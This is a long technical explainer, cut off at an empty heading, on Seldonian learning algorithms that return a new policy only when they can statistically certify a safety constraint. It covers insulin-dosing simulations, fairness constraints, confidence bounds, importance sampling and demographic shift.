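# Learning algorithms that return no policy unless they can certify it as safe

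## Background: learning algorithms that may return no policy

Some machine-learning algorithms return a new way of making decisions only when the data give strong statistical evidence that it meets a stated safety requirement. Otherwise they return nothing, and people keep using their existing method. An example is a program that proposes insulin doses for people with type 1 diabetes, who inject insulin before meals. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which does damage over the years, and too much drives it low (hypoglycaemia), which can cause confusion, coma or death. The program takes in a patient's past records and returns either a new dosing rule or "No Solution Found", in which case the physician's rule stays in force.

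Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) built a program of this kind in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* and ran it on a simulated patient, as an illustration rather than a clinical tool. Their main contribution was a general way to state what such an algorithm must achieve, which later researchers have applied to lending decisions and language models.

### Policies, returns and data

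A policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. In the insulin program a situation consists of a blood sugar reading and the carbohydrate content of the next meal, and the action is a dose:

dose = (blood glucose − target) / CF + carbohydrates / CR

The target is 108 milligrams per decilitre. CF and CR must suit the individual patient, and a CR that is too small makes the doses too large. The baseline policy is the one already in use. In the simulation it consisted of ranges that a physician might set, 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF, and the patient used a new random pair from those ranges each day. The program needed this variation to judge more than one pair. The ranges included settings that cause frequent hypoglycaemia, so the program could do either better or worse than the baseline.

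Each day produces a history, which here is a blood sugar value for every minute. A return is a score for one history. Thomas and colleagues used a return from earlier work that penalises the squared distance from the target, twice as heavily below the target as above it, because low blood sugar is more dangerous. A policy's expected return is its average score over all the days it could produce. Nobody observes that average directly, and returns vary so much from day to day that a short record can make a bad policy look better than a good one.

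Here, a learning algorithm is a function *a* that takes the whole data set D and returns a policy a(D). A conventional algorithm picks the policy with the highest estimated return. In the simulations, it often picked policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its score penalised low blood sugar. The algorithm that could answer "No Solution Found" never returned a policy that made low blood sugar more common in 200 trials, although its designers had allowed for a failure rate of 5%. It sometimes returned a new policy with only one month of data, and always did with about five months.

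### The Seldonian problem

Thomas and colleagues call their formulation a Seldonian optimization problem, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*:

maximise f(a) over all algorithms *a* under consideration,

subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for each i from 1 to n.

Here f(a) measures how useful the algorithm a is, for instance by the expected return of the policies it produces. Each gᵢ measures an undesirable behaviour of a policy, on a scale where zero or less is acceptable. Each δᵢ is an error level, the largest accepted probability that the algorithm returns a policy violating the requirement gᵢ ≤ 0. The requirement and its error level together form a behavioural constraint.

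For the insulin program, g compares the new policy θ with the baseline θ₀:

g(θ) = E[r′(H) | θ₀] − E[r′(H) | θ]

H is a day's history and r′ is a second score that counts only low blood sugar. Suppose for simplicity that r′ is −1 for a day with a hypoglycaemic episode and 0 for any other day. If the baseline leads to episodes on 4 days in 100 and the new policy on 3, then g = −0.04 − (−0.03) = −0.01, and the new policy meets the constraint. If the new policy leads to episodes on 5 days in 100, g is +0.01 and the policy does not meet the constraint. To write down such a g, a user needs only to recognise a bad day. The algorithm's designer has the harder job of ensuring that the algorithm identifies from the data which policies cause bad days.

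The obvious alternative is to subtract from the score a penalty for undesirable behaviour, multiplied by a weight λ. An earlier preprint by Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, shows why λ is hard to choose. They simulated 10,000 data sets of 1,000 job applicants each and fitted an ordinary least-squares line to every data set to predict aptitude from résumé quality. On average the lines favoured one group of applicants over the other by 0.67, on a scale where aptitudes mostly lie between −3 and 3, although the algorithm had no information about group membership. A penalty narrows the gap, but a user who wants it below 0.1 has to find the right λ. With half that value the gap stays well above 0.1, and with double the value the predictions lose accuracy unnecessarily. Finding λ takes data analysis that the user may not be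 able to do, whereas a limit on the gap is in units that the user understands.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) had already given a guarantee of this kind for one type of harm, poor performance. The user picks a performance floor, and the algorithm returns a policy below it with probability at most δ. The Seldonian problem extends this guarantee to a broad class of behaviours and does not prescribe a method. Most published examples search one part of the data for a promising policy and use the rest to compute a confidence bound. *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a UMass tutorial on the framework, describes it as a common misconception that this procedure is *the* Seldonian algorithm.

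### Why the constraint falls on the algorithm

Thomas and colleagues reject the seemingly more natural requirement that the chosen policy be safe with a probability of 95%. A given policy either meets the safety requirement or does not, so for a fixed θ, the probability that g(θ) ≤ 0 is 0 or 1. The data, however, can vary. If the patient had eaten different meals last month, D would have been different, and a(D) might have been too. The guarantee therefore applies to repeated runs of the algorithm. If it were run on many complete data sets drawn from the same source, at most about 5 runs in 100 should end with a violating policy. The guarantee does not give a probability that the particular policy the physician receives is safe.

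Searching only among policies that each look safe at 95% confidence fails when there are many to choose from. Every unsafe policy has some chance of looking safe by luck, and a search for the highest score may select one that did. Thomas and colleagues show that the probability of an unsafe result can reach δ times the number of policies, up to a maximum of 1. The insulin program chose among 27 options, and 27 × 0.05 exceeds 1. The Seldonian constraint therefore applies to the output of the entire procedure, including the search.

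When a harm is itself a matter of chance, the safety guarantee involves two probabilities. For a tumour classifier, a user might define g so that g ≤ 0 when the probability of calling a malignant tumour benign is at most 0.1%. That probability is a fixed property of the classifier. The error level δ limits the probability of drawing training data that lead the algorithm to return a classifier whose probability of making this mistake is above 0.1%.

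The guarantee also applies to each constraint separately, so with two constraints at δ = 0.05, the probability of violating at least one can be as high as 0.10. A user who wants both to hold at a single error level can merge them into one g that equals 0 when both hold and 1 otherwise.

### The formal status of "No Solution Found"

Sometimes no algorithm could give the required guarantee for any new policy. There may be too few records, or the user may have set requirements that cannot all hold at once. The framework therefore also lets an algorithm return a null output, "No Solution Found" (NSF). This helps only if NSF counts as satisfying every constraint, so the published supplement to the 2019 paper sets gᵢ(NSF) ≤ 0. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) set g(NSF) = 0 in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, which uses lending as its running example. Chittepu, Metevier and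 colleagues (2025) do the same in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, where they train language models with a Seldonian algorithm. The two conventions have the same effect, since the constraint depends only on whether g exceeds zero.

In the 2017 preprint, however, Thomas and colleagues wrote gᵢ(NSF) > 0, which is almost certainly a slip. Under that definition, every refusal would be a violation, and an algorithm that refused on more than a fraction δ of data sets would break its guarantee. Yet they conclude in the same passage that adding NSF ensures that Seldonian algorithms exist, and that an algorithm that always returns NSF is one of them, both of which require gᵢ(NSF) ≤ 0.

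Whether g(NSF) = 0 is true or only stipulated depends on the choice of g. In the insulin program, g measures the change from the baseline. A refusal leaves the baseline running, and substituting θ₀ for θ in the formula gives exactly zero, so g(NSF) = 0 is true. Chittepu and colleagues use a fixed standard instead: g is the expected harmfulness of a model's responses, as scored by a learned cost model, minus a tolerance τ. After a refusal the practitioner may go back to a base model, and the method does not establish that the base model's harmfulness is below τ, so g(NSF) = 0 is a stipulation. The algorithm has added no unsafe model, but an unsafe one may still be in use. Thomas and colleagues accept that the null output suits problems where returning it does no harm in itself, usually because an existing mechanism can keep making the decisions. They concede that the framework may not be viable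 where somebody must decide and no usable baseline exists.

Because refusals count as successes, the guarantee limits the share of all data sets on which the algorithm returns a policy that violates the constraint, but not the share of *returned* policies that violate it. For example, if an algorithm returns a policy on 10 of every 100 data sets, and 5 of those policies are unsafe, it satisfies δ = 0.05 even though half of the policies it returns are unsafe.

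### The algorithm that always refuses

An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns NSF satisfies every constraint with probability 1. Thomas and colleagues call it "trivially Seldonian". Only the objective f can penalize it, and they want a properly designed f to do so. One way is to score each NSF as the baseline's expected return, as they do when plotting average results for the insulin program. An algorithm that always returns NSF then scores the same as the baseline, and one that sometimes returns a real improvement, and otherwise returns NSF, scores higher.

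This protection is weaker than the one for safety. A Seldonian algorithm must satisfy the constraints, but it need only *attempt* to maximise f, because finding the true maximum is generally intractable. Weber and colleagues therefore also ask for a property they call consistency. An algorithm is consistent if, whenever an acceptable solution other than NSF exists, the probability that it returns one approaches 1 as the amount of data grows without limit. This rules out an algorithm that always refuses, but it doesn't limit how much data the algorithm may need, so a consistent algorithm could still refuse on every data set that a hospital or a bank will ever collect.

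### Two kinds of error

In the usual design, the algorithm selects one candidate policy and tests its safety on held-out data. If the candidate passes, the algorithm returns it; otherwise it returns the null output, meaning no policy. The test can err by passing an unsafe candidate or by rejecting a safe one.

| | Algorithm returns the candidate | Algorithm returns the null output |
|---|---|---|
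| **Candidate meets the constraint** | Correct acceptance (its probability is the test's power) | False refusal (probability 1 − power) |
| **Candidate violates the constraint** | False acceptance (probability at most δ) | Correct refusal |

The behavioural constraint limits only false acceptances. Statisticians would call a false acceptance a type I error and a false refusal a type II error. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which is about comparing robot policies, uses the terms this way. Its type I error is reporting that the new policy is better when it is not, and its type II error is failing to notice that it is better. "False positive" and "false negative" are less reliable labels because their meaning depends on what a test is meant to detect. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), the tests are meant to detect dangerous failures in AI models, so a false acceptance,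 which means deploying an unsafe model, is a false negative.

For a given candidate and amount of data, a lower δ means fewer false acceptances but more false refusals. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) call this the validity-power tradeoff in *Conformal Policy Control*. Their method makes the choice less all-or-nothing by blending a new policy with a safe one. It uses data from the safe policy to determine how far the blend may depart from that policy.

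The right balance depends on how bad each error is. The red-team paper calculates it from L, the loss from deploying an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. The best rule is to deploy only when the odds that the model is unsafe, given the evidence, are no higher than 1/L. A regulator who regards an unsafe deployment as 100 times as bad as a delay, and who starts from even odds, needs a sample of at least 915 if the harm rate at issue is 1 in 100, and at least 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. In the Seldonian problem, the user chooses δ directly rather than setting a ratio like L, and the loss from a refusal enters only through f.

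A refusal can also be unhelpful without being false in the sense of the table. The search may propose an unsafe candidate even though a safe and better policy exists. The test then correctly rejects the candidate, and the fault lies in the search. The user sees the same message whether the refusal was false, the search failed, there was too little data, or the requirements were impossible to meet.

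### Refusing a policy and abstaining on a case

A refusal applies to a whole policy, so the new dosing rule is not used for any meal. A policy that abstains stays in use but passes a single decision to somebody else. Under Chow's rule, the classical criterion for abstention, a system declines a case when the risk of error is too high. A system's coverage is the share of cases it decides.

The system in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) combines abstention with refusal. Its AI analyst takes a study's data and either rejects the null hypothesis, retains it, or abstains by deferring to a human. The analyst also changes over time, and every proposed update must pass validation before deployment. If an update fails, the system keeps the previous version, which amounts to a refusal. In an experiment on bioequivalence studies, which test whether two versions of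 a drug behave alike in the body, validation blocked four updates. These updates left the analysis unchanged at the sample sizes in the original test grid (24, 36 and 48) but would have raised the type I error rate at other sample sizes.

An algorithm that may return no policy can also consider policies that abstain on individual cases. The safety test then applies to the policy with its abstentions included. The term "refusal" can be confusing with language models, where it usually means that a chatbot turns down a request, a decision on a single case by a model already in use. In the method of Chittepu and colleagues, returning NSF means that the algorithm withholds the newly trained model altogether.

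### Harms that nobody specified

The guarantee covers only the behaviour that g measures. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not address "undesirable behavior that the user never considered" or give machines human-like values.

In the researchers' own insulin experiment, for example, the constraint concerned low blood sugar. The policies the algorithm returned reduced the time the simulated patient spent with low blood sugar, but they often increased the time spent with high blood sugar. For this patient and this form of dosing rule, improving one makes the other worse. The researchers then repeated the experiment with different constraints, in 32 trials instead of 200. When they constrained the time spent with high blood sugar, the algorithm kept to that limit instead. In another variant they constrained the combined score, which permits more low blood sugar in exchange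 for a large enough reduction in high blood sugar. Choosing among these versions of g is a medical judgement, and setting δ = 0.05 does not settle it. Each g is an average over days, so none of them protects the patient on a particular day.

Weber and colleagues found a similar gap in work on fairness. A lending model can satisfy a standard definition of fairness at the moment of decision and still leave a disadvantaged group worse off later. Their constraint applies to the later outcome itself, such as an applicant's savings rate two years after the decision, so the bank must have waited long enough to record it. They also warn in a footnote that an adversary could use their method to enforce bias instead of reducing it, since the procedure never checks whether g describes a harm.

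## How a candidate policy is chosen and tested

Most published Seldonian algorithms follow a procedure that Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2015 in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. It has four steps:

1. Split the records into a search set and a test set.
2. Use the search set to find one candidate policy that performs well and looks likely to pass the test.
3. Use the test set to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's g. This is a number that falls below the true g with probability at most δ.
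4. Return the candidate if the bound is zero or less. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

An unsafe candidate has a true g above zero, so it can pass only if the bound falls below the true value, which happens with probability at most δ. This limit holds even if the search in step 2 uses biased estimates, a rough model or guesswork, as long as it doesn't use the test set. A bad search produces weak policies and refusals.

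The 2015 algorithm's constraint was a minimum level of performance, so it computed a lower bound on the candidate's expected return and compared it with that minimum. This is the same test with the signs reversed.

### Why the test needs its own data

Testing many policies on the same data can multiply the error rate by their number. With two unsafe policies and δ = 0.05, each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the error rate can reach 10%, or 2δ. It reaches that maximum when the two policies never pass on the same data set. Two nearly identical policies would tend to pass on the same data sets, so the error rate would stay close to 5%. The amount of overlap isn't known in advance, so a guarantee has to cover the worst case.

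A separate test set solves this because it is used to test only one policy. The alternative is to test every policy on a short list at a stricter error level. With 27 candidates, each test gets an error level of δ/27, so the 27 error probabilities add up to at most δ. Every test can then use all the data. With Hoeffding's inequality, explained two parts later, 27 simultaneous tests need about 2.1 times as much data as one test. But the list must be fixed before anyone looks at the data, and a search over millions of neural network weights has no such list.

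In 2015 and 2019, Thomas and colleagues put 20% of the data in the search set and 80% in the test set. UMass Amherst's *Safety Test*, a coding tutorial on this step, uses 40% and 60%, calls the choice arbitrary and leaves the best split an open question. A larger search set helps the algorithm find a good candidate, while a larger test set helps a good candidate pass.

### Searching for a candidate that will pass

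The policy with the best estimated performance is often a poor candidate because it may barely satisfy the constraint, and the test would then need a lot of data to confirm that it is safe. The search therefore uses the search set to predict the bound that the test will produce, given the number of records in the test set.

Thomas and colleagues built this prediction into the score that the 2015 search maximises. If a policy's predicted lower bound reaches the performance floor, its score is its predicted performance. Otherwise, its score is the predicted bound. The search therefore moves towards policies predicted to pass and, once it has found some, towards the best performer among them. The regression algorithm from 2019 similarly gives any policy predicted to fail a worse score than every policy predicted to pass, and the score worsens the further the policy misses the limit.

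These predictions tend to be too optimistic. The search picks a candidate partly because it happened to score well on the search set, and it will probably score worse on the test set. In their 2019 algorithm based on Student's t-test, Thomas and colleagues compensate by doubling the predicted margin of error. This sacrifices some performance to avoid needlessly returning no policy.

With few records, more restraint is necessary. The 2015 algorithm can confine its search to mixtures of the baseline policy and a new one:

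mixed policy = (1 − α) × baseline + α × new policy

If α is 0.5 and the baseline chooses an action with probability 0.4, the mixture must choose it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. A small α keeps the candidate close to the baseline but limits how much it can improve. The algorithm chooses α by cross-validation. It divides the search set into as many as 20 parts. For each α, it searches for a policy on all parts but one, scores that policy on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. It then selects the α with the best average score.

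The Seldonian Toolkit's *Example* is a tutorial that rebuilds the insulin program with a different patient simulator. The program searched for a rectangle of CR and CF values, the two dosing parameters, within the range the physician had set. When the search was unrestrained, it kept shrinking the rectangle until only a few days of data remained inside, presumably days that had gone well. A penalty on small rectangles did not fully solve the problem, so the developers fixed the shape as a square with a third of the original area and let the program choose only its position.

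### Computing the bound

Suppose the test set yields m unbiased estimates of g, Z₁ to Zₘ. Each may be far from g, but its expected value is g. For instance, if g is the difference in average prediction error between two groups of job applicants, each Z can be the error for one applicant in the first group minus the error for one in the second. Z̄ is the average of the m estimates.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the upper bound

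U = Z̄ + b √(ln(1/δ) / (2m)),

where b is the range of Z, the distance between its smallest and largest possible values. If the observations are independent, this bound is valid for any distribution with that range and for any number of observations.

Student's t-test gives

U = Z̄ + (s / √m) × t,

where s is the sample standard deviation and t is a constant from the Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. For δ = 0.05 it is about 1.68 when m is near 50. The t-test assumes that the average Z̄ follows a normal distribution, which is often roughly true in large samples.

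As an example, let Z have range 1, a sample mean of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.2, with δ = 0.05. The candidate passes when the amount added to the mean is no more than 0.05. For Hoeffding's inequality this requires

m ≥ ln(20) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 599.1,

or 600 test points. For the t-test, √m must be at least 4t, and 46 points are enough.

| Test points | Hoeffding bound on g | t-test bound on g |
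|---|---|---|
| 46 | +0.130 (refuse) | −0.0005 (return) |
| 100 | +0.072 (refuse) | −0.017 (return) |
| 600 | −0.00004 (return) | −0.037 (return) |

Hoeffding's inequality does not use the sample's small standard deviation. Its bound must also hold for a distribution with half its values at each end of the range, which would have a standard deviation of 0.5.

If δ falls from 0.05 to 0.01, the two methods need 922 and 90 points. If instead δ stays at 0.05 and the sample mean is only half as far below zero, at −0.025, they need about 2,400 and 176. A stricter error level therefore requires much less extra data than a candidate close to the limit, so the search looks for a candidate with some margin. The split also matters because the test set must be large enough. At the original settings, with 1,000 records in all, the candidate passes under Hoeffding's inequality with a test set of 600 but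 not with one of 500.

A third method, the bootstrap, uses the test set to estimate how much the average would vary between data sets. The algorithm draws m values from the test set with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all, and averages them. It does this 2,000 times and sorts the averages. For δ = 0.05, an upper bound on g lies near their 95th percentile. In 2015, Thomas and colleagues used a version called BCa, which adjusts the percentile for bias and skewness. They needed a lower bound for their performance floor, so they used a low percentile.

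A comparison of the methods used a skewed distribution, with samples of 20 to 2,000 and 100,000 trials each, and allowed a 5% error rate. The bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5% throughout. The t-test's rate was lower in small samples and approached 5% in large ones. Another exact bound, used in place of Hoeffding's inequality, made no errors. This means that the bound was looser than the 5% allowance required, and a loose bound delays the approval of safe candidates.

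### Exact and approximate guarantees

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on "reasonable but false assumptions" to satisfy its constraints. An algorithm that uses Hoeffding's inequality can be Seldonian, but one that uses the t-test or the bootstrap is quasi-Seldonian because its error rate may exceed δ when the dataset is small or unusual. In 2015 the corresponding terms were "safe" and "semi-safe".

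Even an exact guarantee holds only if the user knows the true range of Z, the observations are independent, and future cases resemble past ones. Under these conditions, the rate of false acceptances cannot exceed δ, though it may be far lower.

The t-test is least reliable when a harm is rare. Suppose a policy causes a bad outcome in 1% of cases and the user tolerates 0.5%, so the policy is unsafe. With 46 test cases, the probability that no bad outcome appears is 0.99⁴⁶, or about 63%. Every Z then equals −0.005 and the sample standard deviation is zero, so the t-test's bound is also −0.005 and the policy passes. The t-test therefore accepts this unsafe policy at least 63% of the time, not the intended maximum of 5%. On the same 46 clean cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of about +0.175, so the algorithm returns no policy.

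Thomas and colleagues defend approximate methods by pointing out that scientists commonly rely on them, including in high-risk medical research. Exact methods can also need far more data. In the simulated hiring problem from the previous section, they required the gap between the two groups' average prediction errors to be at most 0.1. The exact version, based on Hoeffding's inequality, needed around 300,000 applicants before it returned a solution more often than not, while the approximate version, based on a t-test, needed around 10,000. Over 200 trials, the Hoeffding version never returned a solution that exceeded the limit, and the t-test version returned one in fewer than 5% of trials.

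That defence is convincing for outcomes such as prediction errors, which vary moderately from person to person. It is weaker for rare disasters, because a small sample may contain no sign of the danger. Thomas and colleagues ask designers to state any assumptions they know to be false. They also object to calling an algorithm that uses a t-test Seldonian on the condition that the data are normally distributed, when the designer knows that real data will not be.

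### Estimating the effect of an untried policy

A bank can test a new prediction rule by applying it to old records and measuring its errors. A new policy for sequential decisions is harder to test this way, because the records show what happened after the old policy's actions, and the new policy would have taken different actions that led to different situations.

Importance sampling corrects for this by giving more weight to histories that the new policy would have made more likely. The weight of a history is a product over its decisions:

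w = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that a policy chooses action a in situation s. The algorithm multiplies each history's return by its weight, and on average the result equals the new policy's expected return. The calculation requires the old policy's action probabilities but not the probabilities of the environment's responses, which are the same under both policies and cancel. It gives no information about actions that the old policy never took.

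Weights can vary widely because each is a product of one probability ratio per decision. For example, in a task with 20 decisions between two actions, the old policy might choose each action half the time and the new one might choose the first with probability 0.6. A history with only favoured actions then gets a weight of 1.2²⁰, about 38, and a history with none gets 0.8²⁰, about 0.01. If the new policy chooses the first action with probability 0.9, the largest weight is 1.8²⁰, about 127,000. The average weight is always 1, so a few rare histories account for much of the total weight. Statisticians call such weights heavy-tailed.

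Large weights weaken both kinds of bound. The number of observations Hoeffding's inequality needs grows with the square of the range. If returns lie between 0 and 1, weights of up to 38 raise the requirement from 600 histories to about 880,000. With the t-test, the rare large values inflate the standard deviation when they appear, and the average is too low when they are missing. Thomas and colleagues found that this usually makes the t-test too cautious when it is used for a lower bound on performance. The danger is greater when the weighted quantity is a harm and the algorithm needs an upper bound, because the missing histories then make the policy look safer than it is.

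The exact method from 2015 limits the damage by replacing every weighted return above a threshold c with c itself. If Ȳ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the clipped values, its lower bound is

L = Ȳ − s √(2 ln(2/δ) / m) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(m − 1)).

Clipping non-negative returns at a threshold c can only lower their average, so a lower bound on the clipped average is also a lower bound on the true average. A smaller c shrinks the last term of the bound but cuts more off the high returns. The algorithm uses a twentieth of the data to choose c and the rest to compute the bound.

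The insulin program avoids long products in another way. Its baseline uses one pair of CR and CF values for a whole day, so the program can treat the day as one decision, and the weight is a single ratio. Each of its 27 candidates draws pairs at random from a box that covers a quarter of the physician's range. In the version of importance sampling that Thomas and colleagues used, days whose pair fell inside a candidate's box count equally, and the rest do not count. After a month of data, the estimate for one candidate therefore uses only seven or eight days.

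To get more out of so few days, the program also used predictions from a model of a similar patient. The settings that looked best in the model caused frequent hypoglycaemia, but the program used the model only to subtract predictable variation from its estimates, so the model's errors did not bias them. Without the model, results were somewhat weaker and unsafe policies were somewhat more common, though still well below the 5% limit.

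### The first results: Mountain Car and advertising

In their 2015 paper, Thomas and colleagues tested the procedure on three problems. One was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A trajectory is the record of one attempt. They set the performance floor at an estimate of the initial policy's performance and δ at 0.05.

With 50 trajectories, the exact method did not change the policy in any of 100 trials. It produced safe improvements with 900 trajectories, or with 400 when cross-validation was used. The t-test needed less data than the exact method, and the bootstrap needed the least. With 5,000 trajectories, all three found an optimal policy, so the choice of bound mattered mainly when data were scarce.

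These figures come from the batch algorithm, which runs once on a fixed data set. Thomas and colleagues measured error rates with an incremental version, which runs repeatedly as new data arrive. It reuses earlier test data, which weakens the formal guarantee. On Mountain Car, fewer than 0.6% of its decisions were false acceptances for every type of bound, compared with the 5% allowed. They saw no errors in a small grid world or in an advertising problem based on real data from a large company. The advertising result comes from only 10 trials, so it is weak evidence about the error rate. The incremental version also found better policies from the same amount of data, because each improved policy collected more informative data for the next search.

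### Predicting grades and adjusting insulin

The 2019 experiments applied the method to real records and to harms other than poor performance. Thomas and colleagues predicted the average grades, on a scale from 0 to 4, of 43,303 students in Brazil over their first three semesters of university, using nine entrance exams. The constraint allowed the average prediction errors for women and men to differ by at most 0.05 in either direction, so the algorithm computed two bounds, each at δ/2.

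Three standard methods (linear regression, a neural network and a random forest) underpredicted women's grades relative to men's by 0.27 or 0.28 points. The t-test algorithm left a gap of 0.03 in the other direction, and its predictions were slightly less accurate overall. A penalty on the gap also worked when its weight was well chosen. A weight of 0.1 left a gap of 0.26, and a weight of 1 reduced it to 0.04. But even with a weight of 1, the gap exceeded the limit more often than the 5% that the constraint allowed.

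In this experiment the researchers trained each method 43,303 times, leaving out a different student each time. The training sets were almost identical, so the experiment shows how large the gap was but is weak evidence of how often the algorithm would fail on fresh data. A second experiment on the same records tests that better. The researchers drew training sets of various sizes, with 250 trials at each size, and predicted whether a student's average would reach 3.0 under five different definitions of fairness. The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms violated their constraints in fewer than 5% of trials throughout. Two existing fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each produced unfair classifiers under at least one definition. With small training sets, the Seldonian algorithms often returned nothing or had lower accuracy.

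The insulin experiment used a short list of 27 candidates instead of a separate test set. For each candidate, the program computed a lower bound on the score for avoiding low blood sugar. It also computed an upper bound on the baseline's score, because the baseline's true average was unknown too. Each of the 28 bounds had an error level of 0.05/28, about 0.0018. A candidate counted as safe if its lower bound was at least as high as the baseline's upper bound, and the program chose the safe candidate with the highest estimated return.

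Safe improvements took one to five months of data, whereas the 2017 preprint by Thomas and colleagues gave a range of three to six months. The previous section reported no failures in 200 independent trials, which puts the true failure rate below about 1.5% at 95% confidence. The t-test's safety guarantee therefore held for this simulated patient. The later variants also had no failures, but they had only 32 trials each, which can rule out only failure rates above about 9%.

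The safety requirement caused little delay here. The conventional algorithm, which always returned a policy, needed about 75 days of data before at least 95% of its choices were safe. The quasi-Seldonian program began returning policies frequently at about the same point, so it failed to return one mainly when there was too little data to choose safely. The program needed more data when the constraint counted only the time spent below the threshold for hypoglycaemia, probably because most readings then carried no information about the harm.

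### Limiting the probability of a bad scenario

The constraint in the insulin program applies to an average over days. For a robot, a good average may not be enough if the machine sometimes falls. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) instead limits the probability of a bad scenario. A scenario consists of a starting state and the disturbances that follow, and it is bad if the policy breaks a safety rule or earns less than a stated minimum reward. The method certifies, with confidence 1 − δ, that the probability of a bad scenario is at most ε. In the terms of the previous section, g is this probability minus ε.

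Their method replaces the fixed data set with a simulator. It starts with a small collection of scenarios and searches for a neural network that does well in all of them. The search randomly changes the network's weights and moves them in the directions that score better. A verifier then tests the resulting policy on new random scenarios. If the policy does badly in any of them, the method adds those scenarios to the collection and searches again. Otherwise, it returns the policy with its certificate. It returns "no solution found" if the search fails or the computing budget runs out.

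The simulator can always supply new scenarios, so the method does not have to divide scarce data between search and test. A long run of successes is evidence that few scenarios are bad. If more than 1% were bad, the probability of 459 good ones in a row would be below 0.99⁴⁵⁹, which is just under 1%. With ε and δ both at 1%, Curcio and colleagues report that their verification requires well over 1,000 consecutive successes. However, the proof covers one verification, and a single run of the algorithm may contain several, each with its own chance of error.

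In tests on simulated walking robots, the method certified a minimum reward of 12,240 on the hardest robot, a humanoid, which was higher than the average rewards reported for ten other methods. On a four-legged robot, it certified a minimum of 6,505, while the best average reported elsewhere was 10,133. Only 6 of 25 policies trained and published by other developers passed the safety part of the test.

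The method required a lot of computation. The humanoid took almost 17 hours on up to 1,000 processors, or about 10,900 hours on one, while conventional methods took 5 to 20 hours with a single graphics card. Curcio and colleagues write that their humanoid never falls, whatever its initial state, but the certificate supports only the weaker claim that it fails in at most 1% of simulated scenarios. Adding random noise to the robot's sensors and motors reduced the certified reward to about 10,980, which suggests some robustness, but the researchers have not yet tested the policies on physical machines.

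### Choosing among trained policies with unfamiliar teammates

A warehouse robot may have to share the floor with robots from other companies, some cautious and some reckless. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) adapts the insulin program to this problem. Its algorithm takes a list of already trained policies, records of past interactions and a list of ways the teammates might behave. It tests each of the ℓ candidate policies at an error level of δ/ℓ and returns the one with the highest estimated reward among those that pass, or "No Solution" if none do.

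Plain importance sampling works badly here because episodes are long and it ignores information in the records about the teammates. The algorithm uses part of the data to build a model of the environment and to identify the teammate behaviour that best fits the records. It then combines this model with importance sampling in a doubly robust estimate. The model predicts the outcome, and the importance weights apply only to the difference between the prediction and what happened. A more accurate model makes these differences smaller and the bound tighter. Even with a poor model, the estimate remains unbiased as long as the algorithm knows the policy that collected the data.

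Zorzi and colleagues tested their method on three games of increasing size. In a small coordination game, their method never chose an unreliable policy, while a comparison algorithm that skipped the safety test did so 10% to 25% of the time. In a two-player version of blackjack, their method needed at least 5,000 recorded games to return any policy, and importance sampling without the model returned none even with 10,000. In the largest game, where players cooperate to collect food, the t-test version of their method returned a policy about 75% of the time with 10,000 recorded games.

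In the blackjack tests, the t-test version, which uses an approximate bound, occasionally chose an unreliable policy when the data sets were very small. A version with an exact bound, similar to the one from 2015, did not, but it returned policies less often.

The method assumes that teammates behave as they did in the records and do not adapt to the new policy. A reckless robot that learns to exploit a cautious one would break that assumption. Calculating expected outcomes is also a bottleneck in large environments. Zorzi and colleagues tried to replace this calculation with neural networks and other approximations, without success.

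## When a policy passes the test and is still unsafe

The error level δ limits how often an unlucky sample of test data leads the algorithm to accept an unsafe policy. The safety test also assumes that the test records are genuine, that they resemble the cases where the policy will be used, that g measures the real harm, and that the policy behaves in use as it did in the test. If any of these assumptions is false, more data will not fix the problem, and the algorithm can return an unsafe policy on almost every data set even though its confidence bound is mathematically correct.

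### When the mix of cases changes

Suppose a treatment policy harms 2% of younger patients and 8% of older ones, and the overall rate must not exceed 4%. If 10% of the patients in the test records are older, the overall rate is 2.6% and the policy meets the constraint. If the clinic later starts serving a retirement community and 40% of its patients are older, the rate rises to 4.4%, even though the policy's effect on each group hasn't changed. A larger test set with the original mix of patients would only have estimated the 2.6% more precisely.

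Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022) call this problem demographic shift and offer a solution in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*. Their method assumes that the proportions of the groups change but the mix of cases within each group stays the same. The user specifies the new proportions, or a range for them.

If the clinic knows that 40% of its future patients will be older, the test can give each older patient's record a weight of 4 and each younger patient's record a weight of 2/3. The weighted average then estimates the future rate of 4.4%, and with enough data the test rejects the policy. The weighted estimate is less precise, because a tenth of the records now carries 40% of the weight. Here, 1,000 weighted records give about the same precision as 500 representative ones, so a safe candidate needs roughly twice as much data to pass.

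If the clinic knows only that the share of older patients will lie between 10% and 40%, the policy has to pass at the worst share in that range. The algorithm will then reject this policy even if the share turns out to be 20%, where the harm rate would have been an acceptable 3.2%. The method also gives no protection if the older patients themselves change, for instance by starting a new drug that interacts with the treatment.

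### Forecasting a policy's performance

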